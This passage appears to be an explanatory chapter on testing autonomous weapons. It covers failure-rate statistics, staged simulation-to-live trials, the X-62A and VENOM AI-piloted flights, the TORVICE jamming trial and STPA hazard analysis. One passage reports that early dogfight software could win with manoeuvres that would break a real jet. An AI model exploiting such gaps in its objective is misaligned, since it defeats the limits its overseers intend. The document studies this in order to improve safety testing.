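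When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have done an operation more than 30 times without seeing a disastrous complication. For the gun, 600 trials without a failure give a bound of 0.5 per cent.

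At ten minutes per trial, 2,995 trials take about 500 hours, and they support only a modest claim. If four helicopters visit the base every day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means that the gun fires on one or two of them a year. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. They should agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, because they will be strongly tempted to blame the one bad trial on a faulty cable and leave it out.

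### Thirty trials with the same crew

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but trials with the same crew are not. A crew that misunderstands the veto button may get all its trials wrong, while an unusually alert crew may get them all right. After ten trials with one crew, testers know a lot about that crew but little more than before about other crews.

Statisticians measure this with a within-crew correlation, written ρ. At zero, a crew's result on one trial is no guide to its other results. At one, each crew always does the same thing, so thirty trials with it are worth one. The design effect is the factor by which testers should shrink their number of trials, and for crews that each do m trials it is

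design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 crews, 30 trials per crew and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 600 trials are about as informative as 154 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.5 to about 1.9 per cent. The table shows what other plans would achieve at the same correlation if no trial failed.

| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
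|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 154 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 174 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 308 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 400 | 0.7% |

Doubling the trials per crew adds little information. No matter how many trials the base runs with the same 20 crews, it will never have the equivalent of more than 200 independent trials. Testing more crews provides far more information, but finding them is harder than booking more hours on the range because it takes soldiers away from other work.

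Testers cannot estimate the correlation from trials without any failures, because the results show no differences in failure rate between crews. They have to use a figure from earlier trials with similar crews or show how the bound changes over a plausible range of correlations. Sharing the same day's weather, helicopter pilot or instructor can also make trial results more alike.

### The 1993 results

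The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, where target failure rates are much lower. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or over a million years, before it failed. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years to occur.

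It makes sense to ask how often software fails, even though a program does the same thing every time it receives the same input. Some engineers object that this consistency means software has no failure probability. Butler and Finelli accept that software does not wear out like a machine part, but its inputs arrive more or less at random, so its wrong outputs do too.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the testing problem, which is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. But if the versions share a weakness that makes two of them fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers would go on believing the system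 was several hundred times more reliable than it is. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

The base would make the same mistake if it assumed that the gun's software and its operator err independently, since glare can cause both to err.

Nobody expects an air-defence gun to meet an airliner's standard, but even supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 helicopter approaches would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or almost six years of testing around the clock. Testers can run software alone much faster. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program handling one input a month could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a crew cannot work through ten helicopter approaches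 a second, and the gun's software handles a constant stream of radar data rather than one input a month.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), two specialists in software reliability, revisited their 1993 work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers now let engineers simulate very extensive testing. The weak points are then the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was correct. A million simulated approaches show little if the oracle marks some wrong shots as right, even if the simulation closely resembles a real approach.

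Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone can afford. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though people often credit them with one. A simple mechanical stop that keeps the gun's barrel away from the town could support a much stronger claim than the gun's image-recognition software. The general problem remains, however. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a talk, was still about expensive analyses whose claims that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

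### What earlier evidence can add

The base usually knows something about the failure rate before its trials begin, perhaps from records of another site or an earlier model of the gun. A Bayesian analysis expresses what people believe before the trials as a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. It can then give, for example, a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below some figure. The zero-failure bound identifies rates at which a run this long without a failure would be surprising, but it does not give the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

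Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this method to ask how much confidence perfect performance should give. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving it the same chance of running for another billion.

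A strong prior can justify more confidence than the trials alone, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who will test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

Earlier evidence can help a good deal when the claims are more modest. Suppose another base has recorded 1,000 helicopter approaches to the same gun without a failure. Because the sites differ, the testers decide to count those approaches as 500. Adding them to 600 independent trials of their own, also without a failure, lowers the bound from 0.5 to about 0.27 per cent. However, this lower bound depends on the testers' choice to count each approach as half. If the other base has no flights at dusk, its records may deserve no weight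 in assessing the risk from low sun.

A manufacturer's good track record adds less assurance than people might expect. If a company's method has succeeded on all of its last n projects, the next project resembles those, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 11/12, so there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the new gun will fall short.

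Testers who want to avoid these judgments sometimes use a prior meant to express ignorance, but there are several such priors, and they give different results. After 600 clean trials, two common ones give expected failure rates of 0.17 and 0.08 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives such conflicts as a reason to use real information when an event has not yet happened. It also warns against using the 95 per cent bound as a cautious estimate of the failure rate. A commander who did this would judge a gun with 60 clean trials ten times as dangerous as one with 600, although neither has ever failed.

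That advice seems right, but a gun's supporters could easily build their optimism into the prior without anyone noticing. The base could ask for the result under both a sceptical and a favourable prior, with written reasons for each. If the gun looks acceptable only under the favourable prior, the trials haven't settled whether it is acceptable.

### Measuring a rate and hunting for failures

To estimate how often the gun fails, testers need trials that resemble its use, with about the same share of night flights, rain, tired crews and jammed radios. To find out how it fails, they should instead spend their time on conditions where trouble seems likely. Most programmes need both kinds of test, but the failure rate from the second kind should not be taken as the rate to expect in use.

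Testers cannot try every condition. Twenty factors with three settings each make about 3.5 billion combinations, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of conditions. Its guidebook recommends several ways to choose which ones to test.

A **designed experiment** varies several factors together according to a plan. Suppose testers want to know how the gun's crews cope with low sun, a dead radio, four proposals at once and the end of a long shift. Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 16 combinations. Testers can estimate the average effect of each factor from eight carefully chosen combinations, provided interactions among three or more factors are small. Changing one factor at a time would never show that crews can manage low sun or a dead radio alone but fail when they face both. With only eight combinations, though,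 testers may see that some pair of factors causes trouble without knowing which pair.

In **boundary search**, testers look for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. A computer model of the gun might recognise a helicopter with the sun 12 degrees above the horizon but misidentify it at 8 degrees. The search program then tries 10 degrees, then 9 or 11, until it finds the boundary. The testers can run their expensive live flights near the boundary instead of at noon, when they already know the gun works. The method depends on the model putting the boundary in roughly the right place.

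In **adversarial testing**, a team or a program plays the enemy to find weaknesses. It might copy a helicopter's identification signal, send decoys or attack during a shift change. One drawback, according to the Department of Defense, is that testers' assumptions about how an enemy behaves may not match real threats.

A team trying to make a gun fail picks the attempts it expects to work, so 40 failures in 100 attempts do not show that the gun would fail 40 per cent of the time in ordinary use. The figure also depends on the team's skill and effort. Similarly, 100 trials without a failure in good weather do not set an upper limit on the gun's failure rate across all weather conditions. Littlewood and Strigini say that software test cases in general must be statistically representative of real inputs to be used for predicting reliability. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find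 bugs.

When testers deliberately search for failures, finding few is poor evidence that the weapon is safe, and finding many is not necessarily a reason to reject it. The total alone could therefore mislead a commander.

### Weighting the hard conditions

Testers can still use results from a hard condition in an overall estimate if they know how common the condition is. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use, and add up the results:

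overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here w is a condition's share of use, p is the failure rate in it, and the shares add up to one.

Suppose the gun and its crew would fire on 10 per cent of friendly helicopters when someone is jamming the identification signal, and jamming affects 1 per cent of approaches. Jamming then adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If jamming is ten times as common in war, it adds 1 percentage point, even though the gun and crews are the same. If the failure rate without jamming is 0.2 per cent, the overall rate rises from about 0.3 per cent in peacetime to about 1.2 per cent in war.

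Trials that copy peacetime use could easily miss this. Out of 600 approaches, only about six would involve jamming, and there is a 53 per cent chance that all six would go well. It is better to run 100 trials with jamming and then weight the results by how often jamming is expected in use. Pooling those 100 with 100 ordinary trials and counting failures would probably give a rate of about 5 per cent, which would not match the failure rate in either peacetime or war.

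The share assigned to each condition also needs evidence. The base can get peacetime shares from its flight and radio logs, but for wartime shares it has to rely on intelligence and guesswork. Testers should therefore report the failure rate in each condition as well as the weighted total, so that a commander who learns that jamming has become more common can recalculate the total without waiting for new trials.

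### Growth curves and software changes

Unlike the gun discussed so far, a system in development changes during its trials because engineers fix what goes wrong. A performance growth curve plots a measure of failure, such as wrong decisions or losses of control per 100 trials, as the fixes accumulate. Testers fit a mathematical model to the points and use it to predict when the system will be good enough. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends these curves for judging progress and spotting a system that is falling behind.

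Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a military-style command and control system. By its 40th failure, the software had run for 6,380 units of time, and a growth model put the average time to the next failure at 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the model's estimate had risen to 1,054. Making the software more than three and a half times as reliable had taken nearly twelve times as much running.

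Such diminishing returns are normal because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Extending a curve into the future is risky because the model may be wrong and, according to the guidebook, most models leave out changes in the environment. If testing gradually moves from foggy mornings to clear afternoons, the failure curve will fall even if nobody has improved the gun. Crews who see the same scenarios every month will also get better at them. A fair curve needs a fixed set of conditions, plus some new scenarios and fresh crews at each stage.

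A more basic difficulty is that the curve describes successive versions of the gun. Suppose the gun fails on trial 580, the engineers correct the software, and the last 20 trials go well. The corrected version has been through only those 20 trials, so the base cannot claim that it failed once in 600 trials, or that it never failed in 600. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 14 per cent.

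Counting only those 20 makes sense because a fix can make the gun less safe, even though most fixes probably make it safer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that some large systems reach a stage where another fix is as likely to do harm as good. If engineers retrained the gun's software on pictures of helicopters against a low sun, for example, the retraining could also change how the software classifies helicopters in rain.

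Earlier trials still provide some evidence if the engineers can show that the change did not affect what those trials tested. A correction to the screen's brightness should not affect the mechanical stop on the barrel, but it could well affect how quickly operators notice a proposal. Repeating old trials on the new version is also useful, but if the engineers used those scenarios to guide their fixes, good results mainly show that the old failures have not come back. The base therefore also needs some trials that the engineers have never seen.

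Trials show even less about software that keeps learning after it enters service, because nobody may have tested the version in use next month. The Department of Defense calls test results for such systems "only a snapshot". It also warns that these systems can lose the ability to handle rare but important situations they were trained for if those situations don't come up in everyday use.

### Untried conditions and an enemy who adapts

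If all 2,995 clean approaches took place without snow, the bound of 1 in 1,000 does not apply to approaches in snow. Engineers may have good physical reasons to expect that snow makes no difference, but a claim about snow would then depend on those reasons rather than on the trials.

Armies also use weapons in conditions that nobody planned for. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb as an example of how users adapt their equipment. The US military developed it to hit fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. Similarly, if soldiers moved a base's gun to guard a convoy, they would need to work out which of its trials still applied.

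An enemy who exploits a weakness deliberately makes the conditions that expose it more common. If the enemy jams every approach, the gun's failure rate rises from about 0.3 per cent to 10 per cent. Against such an enemy, the failure rate in the worst condition it can create matters more than the average over all conditions.

Hunting for failures is more useful here than measuring a rate, because it is closer to what the enemy does. But there is no equivalent of the 3/n rule for a hunt that finds nothing, since the next team may think of something the last one did not. Testers can at least report how hard they looked, for example that six people with two jammers and a copy of the software spent three weeks trying to make the gun fire on a helicopter and found no way to do it. A commander can then compare those people, that equipment and that time with what the enemy has.

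## From simulation to live exercises

Test teams usually begin with computer simulations, which can be cheap and harmless. But even a million simulated helicopter approaches can leave out the glare, radio faults and frightened people that cause accidents. Teams therefore add real equipment, real people and some danger in steps, using the results so far to decide whether the next step is worth its risk.

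### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Military testers call part of a test *live* if real people operate real equipment, as when a soldier uses a working console or a crew flies a helicopter. In a *virtual* part, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a *constructive* part, both the people and the equipment are simulated, as with a swarm of drones that exists only in software.

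One test can combine live, virtual and constructive parts. At the base, the gun's operator might sit at the real display while a pilot in a distant simulator flies a medical helicopter and a computer adds twelve hostile drones. The operator sees all thirteen aircraft and has to veto firing on the helicopter. A mistake hurts nobody because no real aircraft are flying, but the pilot can still answer the radio or turn away, which a scripted helicopter could not do. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive parts and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures, but it warns that linking the three is technically difficult.

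Test reports should state where the simulated object enters the system. If the computer draws a simulated helicopter directly on the operator's screen, the test covers the operator but bypasses the radar, the camera and the recognition software. Feeding simulated radar returns and pictures into the software covers more of the system, but still leaves out the real sensors and problems such as dust on the camera lens. Testing the whole system, from the sensors to the operator's veto button, requires a real object in front of real sensors.

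### Eight stages for one gun

The base could take its gun through eight stages, starting with **computer-only simulation**. Software simulates the gun, the operator, the weather and the enemy, and testers can run thousands of approaches overnight. The guidebook recommends running the system's actual software where practical, but adds that software designed to run at normal speed may become less realistic when sped up. This stage can show that the gun breaks its rules, for instance by aiming into a blocked sector after a restart. It cannot show how often operators miss a wrong proposal, because testers have to enter that rate themselves, and if they assume 10 per cent, even a million runs will only reproduce that assumption. The simulation puts nobody in physical danger, but people could get hurt in later stages if the results make testers overconfident.

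Putting operators in a simulator makes it possible to measure what was previously assumed. Crews from ordinary units use the real display under the eight-second time limit. The main danger is that they learn the wrong lesson. If every simulated helicopter is easy to recognise, they will expect real ones to be easy too.

**Recorded real data** includes the birds, dust and low sun that the simulation's programmers forgot. Testers replay what the base's radar and cameras picked up over past months and check how the gun's software responds. This is also harmless, but the recording doesn't change with the software's actions. If the software tries to turn the camera for a closer look, the recording will still show whatever the camera was pointing at that day.

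In **silent operation**, the gun's sensors and software monitor the real sky while crews defend the base with their existing weapons. The gun is unloaded, and the software logs its proposals without showing them to anyone. Testers later compare the log with flight records and the crews' decisions. At four helicopter visits a day, the base would need about two years to collect 2,995 approaches, so silent operation measures common mistakes better than rare ones. If nobody attacks in that time, testers can count false alarms but not missed drones. The method is also safe only while the proposals stay hidden, because a crew that sees them may start acting on them.

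A **surrogate** is a stand-in for the real system. Testers could mount the gun's sensors and software on a trailer, with a camera in place of the barrel, and cut the link to the operator to see what the machine does next. The trailer or a falling target drone could still hit someone, but nothing can shoot. For aircraft, the guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics to small, cheap drones, then to a converted fighter, and finally to the aircraft that will carry the software in service. It warns that results from a surrogate may not apply to the real system. For example, a light camera mount turns faster than a heavy gun, so tests on the trailer would overstate how quickly the gun reacts.

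**Live trials with inert weapons** use the real gun with dummy ammunition against real drones and a helicopter. Testers can finally measure how long the gun takes to stop after a veto. These trials are still dangerous because a moving turret can crush a hand, aircraft can collide, and somebody can load live ammunition by mistake.

In a **force-on-force exercise**, a second unit attacks the base and tries to win, often using lasers and sensors instead of bullets to score hits. For the first time, the crew faces opponents who choose when to attack, and who might wait for the shift change or send a drone in behind the helicopter. Even without live ammunition, tired soldiers, vehicles and low-flying drones can cause fatal accidents in the dark.

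**Live fire** adds recoil, smoke, noise and falling metal. Testers learn whether the gun hits its target, where the misses land, and whether the gun's vibration blurs its camera. But this stage is less realistic than the earlier ones in one respect. The gun crew cannot practise the most important veto, because no responsible range officer would send a crewed helicopter towards a loaded gun. An uncrewed target that transmits a helicopter's identification signal is a partial substitute, but the operator will know that nobody is on board.

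The base has to set its own pass marks. The table suggests what kind of evidence would justify each step.

| Stage | Evidence that would justify moving on |
|---|---|
| Computer-only simulation | The gun keeps to its fixed limits in every run, and testers have found the cause of each wrong proposal |
| Operators in a simulator | Ordinary crews veto friendly aircraft in time, with as many proposals at once as the base expects |
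| Recorded real data | On recordings that the developers have never used, the error rate is close to what the simulation predicted |
| Silent operation | Months of real traffic produce few wrong proposals, and testers know which conditions cause them |
| Surrogate | The machine stays harmless through link failures and restarts, and the crew notices each failure |
| Inert weapons | Detection, decision and stopping fit within eight seconds on the real gun |
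| Force-on-force | Crews still veto friendly aircraft while an enemy with a free hand is attacking |
| Live fire | Rounds land where calculations predicted, and noise and smoke do not spoil the crew's decisions |

Passing the live-fire stage is not enough to decide whether the base should use the gun. If the gun fails at any stage, engineers should return it to the earlier stage where they can test the repair most cheaply. For example, if smoke from live fire blocks the camera's view, they can film the smoke and test the repair on recorded data before anyone fires another round.

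### Checking a simulation against the range

Early results are reliable only to the extent that the simulation matches the real world. The guidebook calls the mismatch the "reality gap" and treats simulation as a complement to live testing, never a replacement.

In a fair check of the simulation, the simulation team writes down what it expects the gun to do in the planned conditions before a day of live flights. The range team then carries out the flights in those conditions, and someone who did not build the simulation compares the results with the predictions. If the simulation team sees the results first, it can adjust the model to fit them, and the adjusted model may still be wrong about later flights.

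The guidebook advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the simulation predicts that the gun will detect drones 3 kilometres away on average, with a standard deviation (how far results typically fall from the average) of 0.2 kilometres. The live flights have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.6 kilometres. If the base needs at least 2 kilometres to deal with a raid and the distances follow a bell curve, the simulation predicts that about one detection in 3.5 million will come too late, while the live results imply one in 21.

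Testers should then look at which flights the simulation got wrong. If all the late detections came at dusk, the simulation may be good enough for planning daytime trials but useless for evening ones. Calling a simulation "validated" doesn't help much without specifying the conditions.

Sensors cause many of these gaps. A simulated camera has a clean lens and never shakes, and simulated rain may dim the whole picture evenly, whereas real rain leaves drops on the glass. Simulated opponents fly programmed routes and don't learn from losing drones. Simulated operators' decision times may be drawn at random from measurements of rested people, but real operators under attack may all slow down in the same minute, just as four proposals arrive.

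Errors in a simulation can make a weapon look either better or worse than it is. For example, simulated attacking drones never run out of battery or get lost, so a simulated raid can be harder to stop than a real one. Testers therefore have to find out which way a simulation is wrong, rather than just subtract a fixed safety margin from its results.

### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, an American research aircraft, provides one of the better public records of software moving from simulation into the air. It is a two-seat F-16 that software can fly and that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA used it in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme begun in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft.

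The work began with a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how teams pitted their software against DARPA's simulated opponents, other finalists and expert human pilots, using a detailed model of how an F-16 flies. In August 2020, the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

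According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations did not require the software "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Software trained that way could win with a turn that would tear a real jet apart, which a human opponent would have learned not to attempt. The programme added structural limits before the live flights. This gap was easy to spot because everyone knows that aircraft can break, but gaps that nobody thinks of are harder to close.

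The first flights under AI control took place in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI programs from four organisations flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DARPA skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. This was reasonable because the X-62A already had a safety pilot who could take over. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement gives no details of these differences, so outsiders cannot judge whether the simulation was slightly off or badly wrong.

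Engineers then updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. No single version flew for long, so the flights are weak evidence about how safe the final software was, but they show that the team could change software repeatedly without losing an aircraft.

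In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones and finished with the two jets meeting nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, as seems likely, they would have covered the distance in little more than a second. (Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2. It also places the 21 flights before the dogfights, while the Air Force's release seems to include the dogfights among them.)

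Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Since dozens of F-16s and F/A-18s have collided in mid-air over the past few decades, that is a real achievement. But the dogfights did not test whether the pilots would have disconnected the AI in time if they had needed to. To find out, testers would have to deliberately make the AI do something dangerous, at a safe height and distance, and time the pilots' response.

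DARPA studied how pilots behave when software does the flying. Test pilots flew in L-29 training jets fitted with sensors that recorded their physical reactions. While the pilots worked on wider battle management, researchers looked for signs that they trusted the AI. A pilot's calm may indicate trust in the software, but the sensor readings don't show whether that trust is justified.

### What the dogfights left out

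The results of the dogfights are classified, so the public does not know who won. A larger gap, which Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, is that the AI did not have to find its opponent with sensors, because the opponent's aircraft supplied its own data. A real enemy does not broadcast its position, and a pilot's sensors can produce false warnings or lose a target against the sky. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that the X-62A had not faced jamming, uncooperative opponents or any mission except air combat. He had a reason to point out such gaps, because he was presenting training software he had designed partly to fill them. The X-62A's later tests support his point about sensors.

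The flights also had little to do with control over the use of force. Nobody fired a weapon, the opponent was known in advance, and the safety pilots were there to prevent a crash rather than to judge whether a target was lawful. An equivalent trial at the base would tell the operator what every object was and leave them only to keep the turret from hitting the wall. Such a trial could be well worth running, but it would not show how the operator would handle the helicopter.

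### The X-62A's successors

In April 2026, the X-62A flew with a Legion Pod, a sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. The AI used the pod's data to intercept a live T-38 jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes this as a move from simulated target data to the aircraft's own sensor, which closes part of the gap that Search described.

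Lockheed Martin, which makes the pod and built the AI, reported the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. Even if the 27 intercepts came from only 27 attempts, all independent, the true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent. An intercept here meant flying into a good position, without firing. The target was a single known jet, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the AI could tell a friend from an enemy.

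A second set of flights that month put another company's AI on the aircraft and tested stricter rules for keeping it within set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter, also flown on the X-62A, that kept a human pilot within limits the pilot was deliberately trying to break.

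A single research jet allows only limited testing, so the Air Force and DARPA have also converted ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. Its simulations began in 2024 and by April 2025 had progressed from one-against-one to two-against-two combat, at close and long range, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. Pilots began checking the modified jets in flight in June 2026, and DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown one in Florida.

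A test pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop", while *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) calls it "human-in-the-loop". DARPA's term fits better because the AI keeps flying unless the pilot steps in. Neither term specifies who would approve an attack, because in these tests the pilot supervises the flying.

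The plan is to move from single aircraft to several at once, DARPA's programme manager told Shephard Media (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). That step will make supervision much harder to test. A pilot directing four uncrewed aircraft can't feel one of them start to do something odd, as a pilot in the cockpit can. The pilot will have to notice it on a screen, and may be looking at the other three.

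### Jamming robot vehicles in South Australia

The X-62A's dogfights did not include electronic attack, but a ground trial that year focused on it. From 4 September to 5 October 2023, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States ran TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments) at the Cultana Training Area. Janes lists two British Viking robots, plus a Jeep and two Ford Raptors carrying US Army autonomy software. Britain and the United States supplied the vehicles, and Australia attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers, and interference with their positioning and timing signals.

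According to InnovationAus, the vehicles were surrogates for uncrewed missile launchers and other vehicles that fire at long range. A Ford pickup that loses its position in the desert might drive into a ditch. A launcher that did the same in war might calculate its shot from the wrong place. Using the pickup let the scientists study the navigation failure without firing a weapon. But tests with a pickup cannot show whether the launcher's crew would notice that the position on their screen was wrong, or what they would do next.

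Having a different country carry out the attack was a sound choice, because people who build a vehicle tend to jam it in the ways they have prepared for. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) gives the trial's purpose as finding and resolving the weaknesses of autonomous systems under electronic attack. The governments have published very little about which weaknesses they found. There seem to be no public figures for how often the vehicles got lost, how long operators took to notice, or how often anyone had to intervene. The obvious reason is that a list of what works against these vehicles would help an enemy, but it leaves outsiders able to learn little from TORVICE beyond its design.

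A similar trial for the gun would need to record what the operators do as carefully as what the machine does. Testers could shift the gun's reported position by 200 metres, leave everything else working and see which operators notice. A working screen that shows everything in slightly the wrong place is much more dangerous than a dead one, because a dead screen is easy to spot.

### Ordinary units, early or late

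Some developers want ordinary soldiers to try a system as soon as it runs, while others want specialists to understand the risks first. A story in Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) shows what the first group hopes to gain. For six days, engineers improved the software that a DARPA team's robot used to spot people, while US Marines walked around in front of it. They then parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it unseen. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who was disguised as a fir tree.

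The engineers had six days of data on people walking but apparently none on people somersaulting. They needed testers who wanted to beat the machine and didn't know how it was supposed to work. The story is an official's recollection, not a published finding, but the weakness it describes is believable.

The Department of Defense guidebook supports early involvement. It describes experimentation as a process of discovery rather than certification, in which testers accept and document higher technical risk. It also suggests merging training with testing early on, so that experienced operators help shape the software while getting used to it. But operators who helped build a system may trust it more than newcomers would, so they should not be the only people who later test it.

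General Mark Kelly, a former head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, insisted that fighter pilots must be completely satisfied that uncrewed partners are safe before the service buys thousands of them. Otherwise, he argued, pilots would resist the technology. Kelly was talking about purchases, but his point also applies to trials. A unit that sees a prototype crash into its vehicles in the first week may refuse to rely on a much better version two years later. Ordinary soldiers are also in a weaker position than test pilots, who chose the job, know the aircraft's weak points and can call off a flight. A private sent to an exercise has little say in it and may not know that the software is new.

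Much of this disagreement disappears once testers keep the people in a trial away from anything that can hurt them. Ordinary crews can try to fool the gun's software in the simulator stage, or hide under a cardboard box and walk past an unarmed camera, long before testers introduce ammunition. The Marines faced little physical risk in their trial. For trials like these, waiting for a full risk analysis mainly delays the discovery of faults.

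Some weaknesses are hard to test for because they appear only when heavy or fast machines are moving near tired people, as in a night exercise with dozens of drones overhead. Specialists should go first, because they can find the most obvious dangers with fewer people exposed. But they will miss some dangers because they are alert, well briefed and on good terms with the engineers. An ordinary unit eventually has to take part, and its soldiers should be told beforehand what the specialists found and which conditions nobody has tested.

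## Keeping a live test safe

A night exercise with an ordinary unit puts loaded guns, fast drones and tired soldiers in the same place. Before allowing it, the base has to find the hazards, judge how bad and how likely each one is, add safeguards, and get someone with authority to accept the remaining risk. Everyone should also agree beforehand on a list of reasons for stopping the test.

Suppose the base plans 300 live-fire runs in which target drones fly towards the gun over an empty range. Some represent hostile drones, and others transmit a helicopter's identification signal.

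### Finding the hazards

A common way to look for hazards is to ask which parts could break, but accidents can also happen when every part works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. The Department of Defense guidebook lists it among the methods for dealing with safety problems in autonomous systems. It has four steps:

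1. The team writes down the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death, and the situations that could lead to them, such as the gun firing with a crewed aircraft in its line of fire.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The commander gives the operator orders, the operator can veto the gun's proposals, and the screen shows the operator what the gun is doing.
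3. For each command in the diagram, it asks how the command could be unsafe.
4. It works out what could bring each unsafe command about.

In the third step, STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe command. The table applies them to the operator's veto.

| How the veto could be unsafe | What it could look like at the base |
|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | The gun proposes a friendly helicopter and nobody presses the button |
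| The operator gives it when it does harm | The operator vetoes a hostile drone, which reaches the barracks |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The operator presses with half a second left, but the gun needs a full second to cancel |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The helicopter passes behind a hill, and the software treats it as a new object when it reappears and starts a new clock |

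In the last case, nothing has broken. The operator correctly vetoed the helicopter, the radar lost it when it went out of sight, and the software gave it a new number when it reappeared. The veto no longer applies, but the operator believes that the helicopter is safe and is looking at something else. The engineers could make the veto carry over to any object that reappears nearby, or make the screen flag that object. The testers can stage this case by flying a target drone behind a hill.

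The gun fires whenever it receives no veto, even if the only reason is a frozen screen. For the trial, the base can add a switch that the range safety officer has to hold down for the gun to fire.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) offer a related method for studying each exchange between a person and a machine. They ask whether the person uses the machine's output as the designers intended, and whether that output is accurate, stable and understandable in time. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers but keeps changing it. Controllers may start to ignore the recommendations, or follow them without understanding them.

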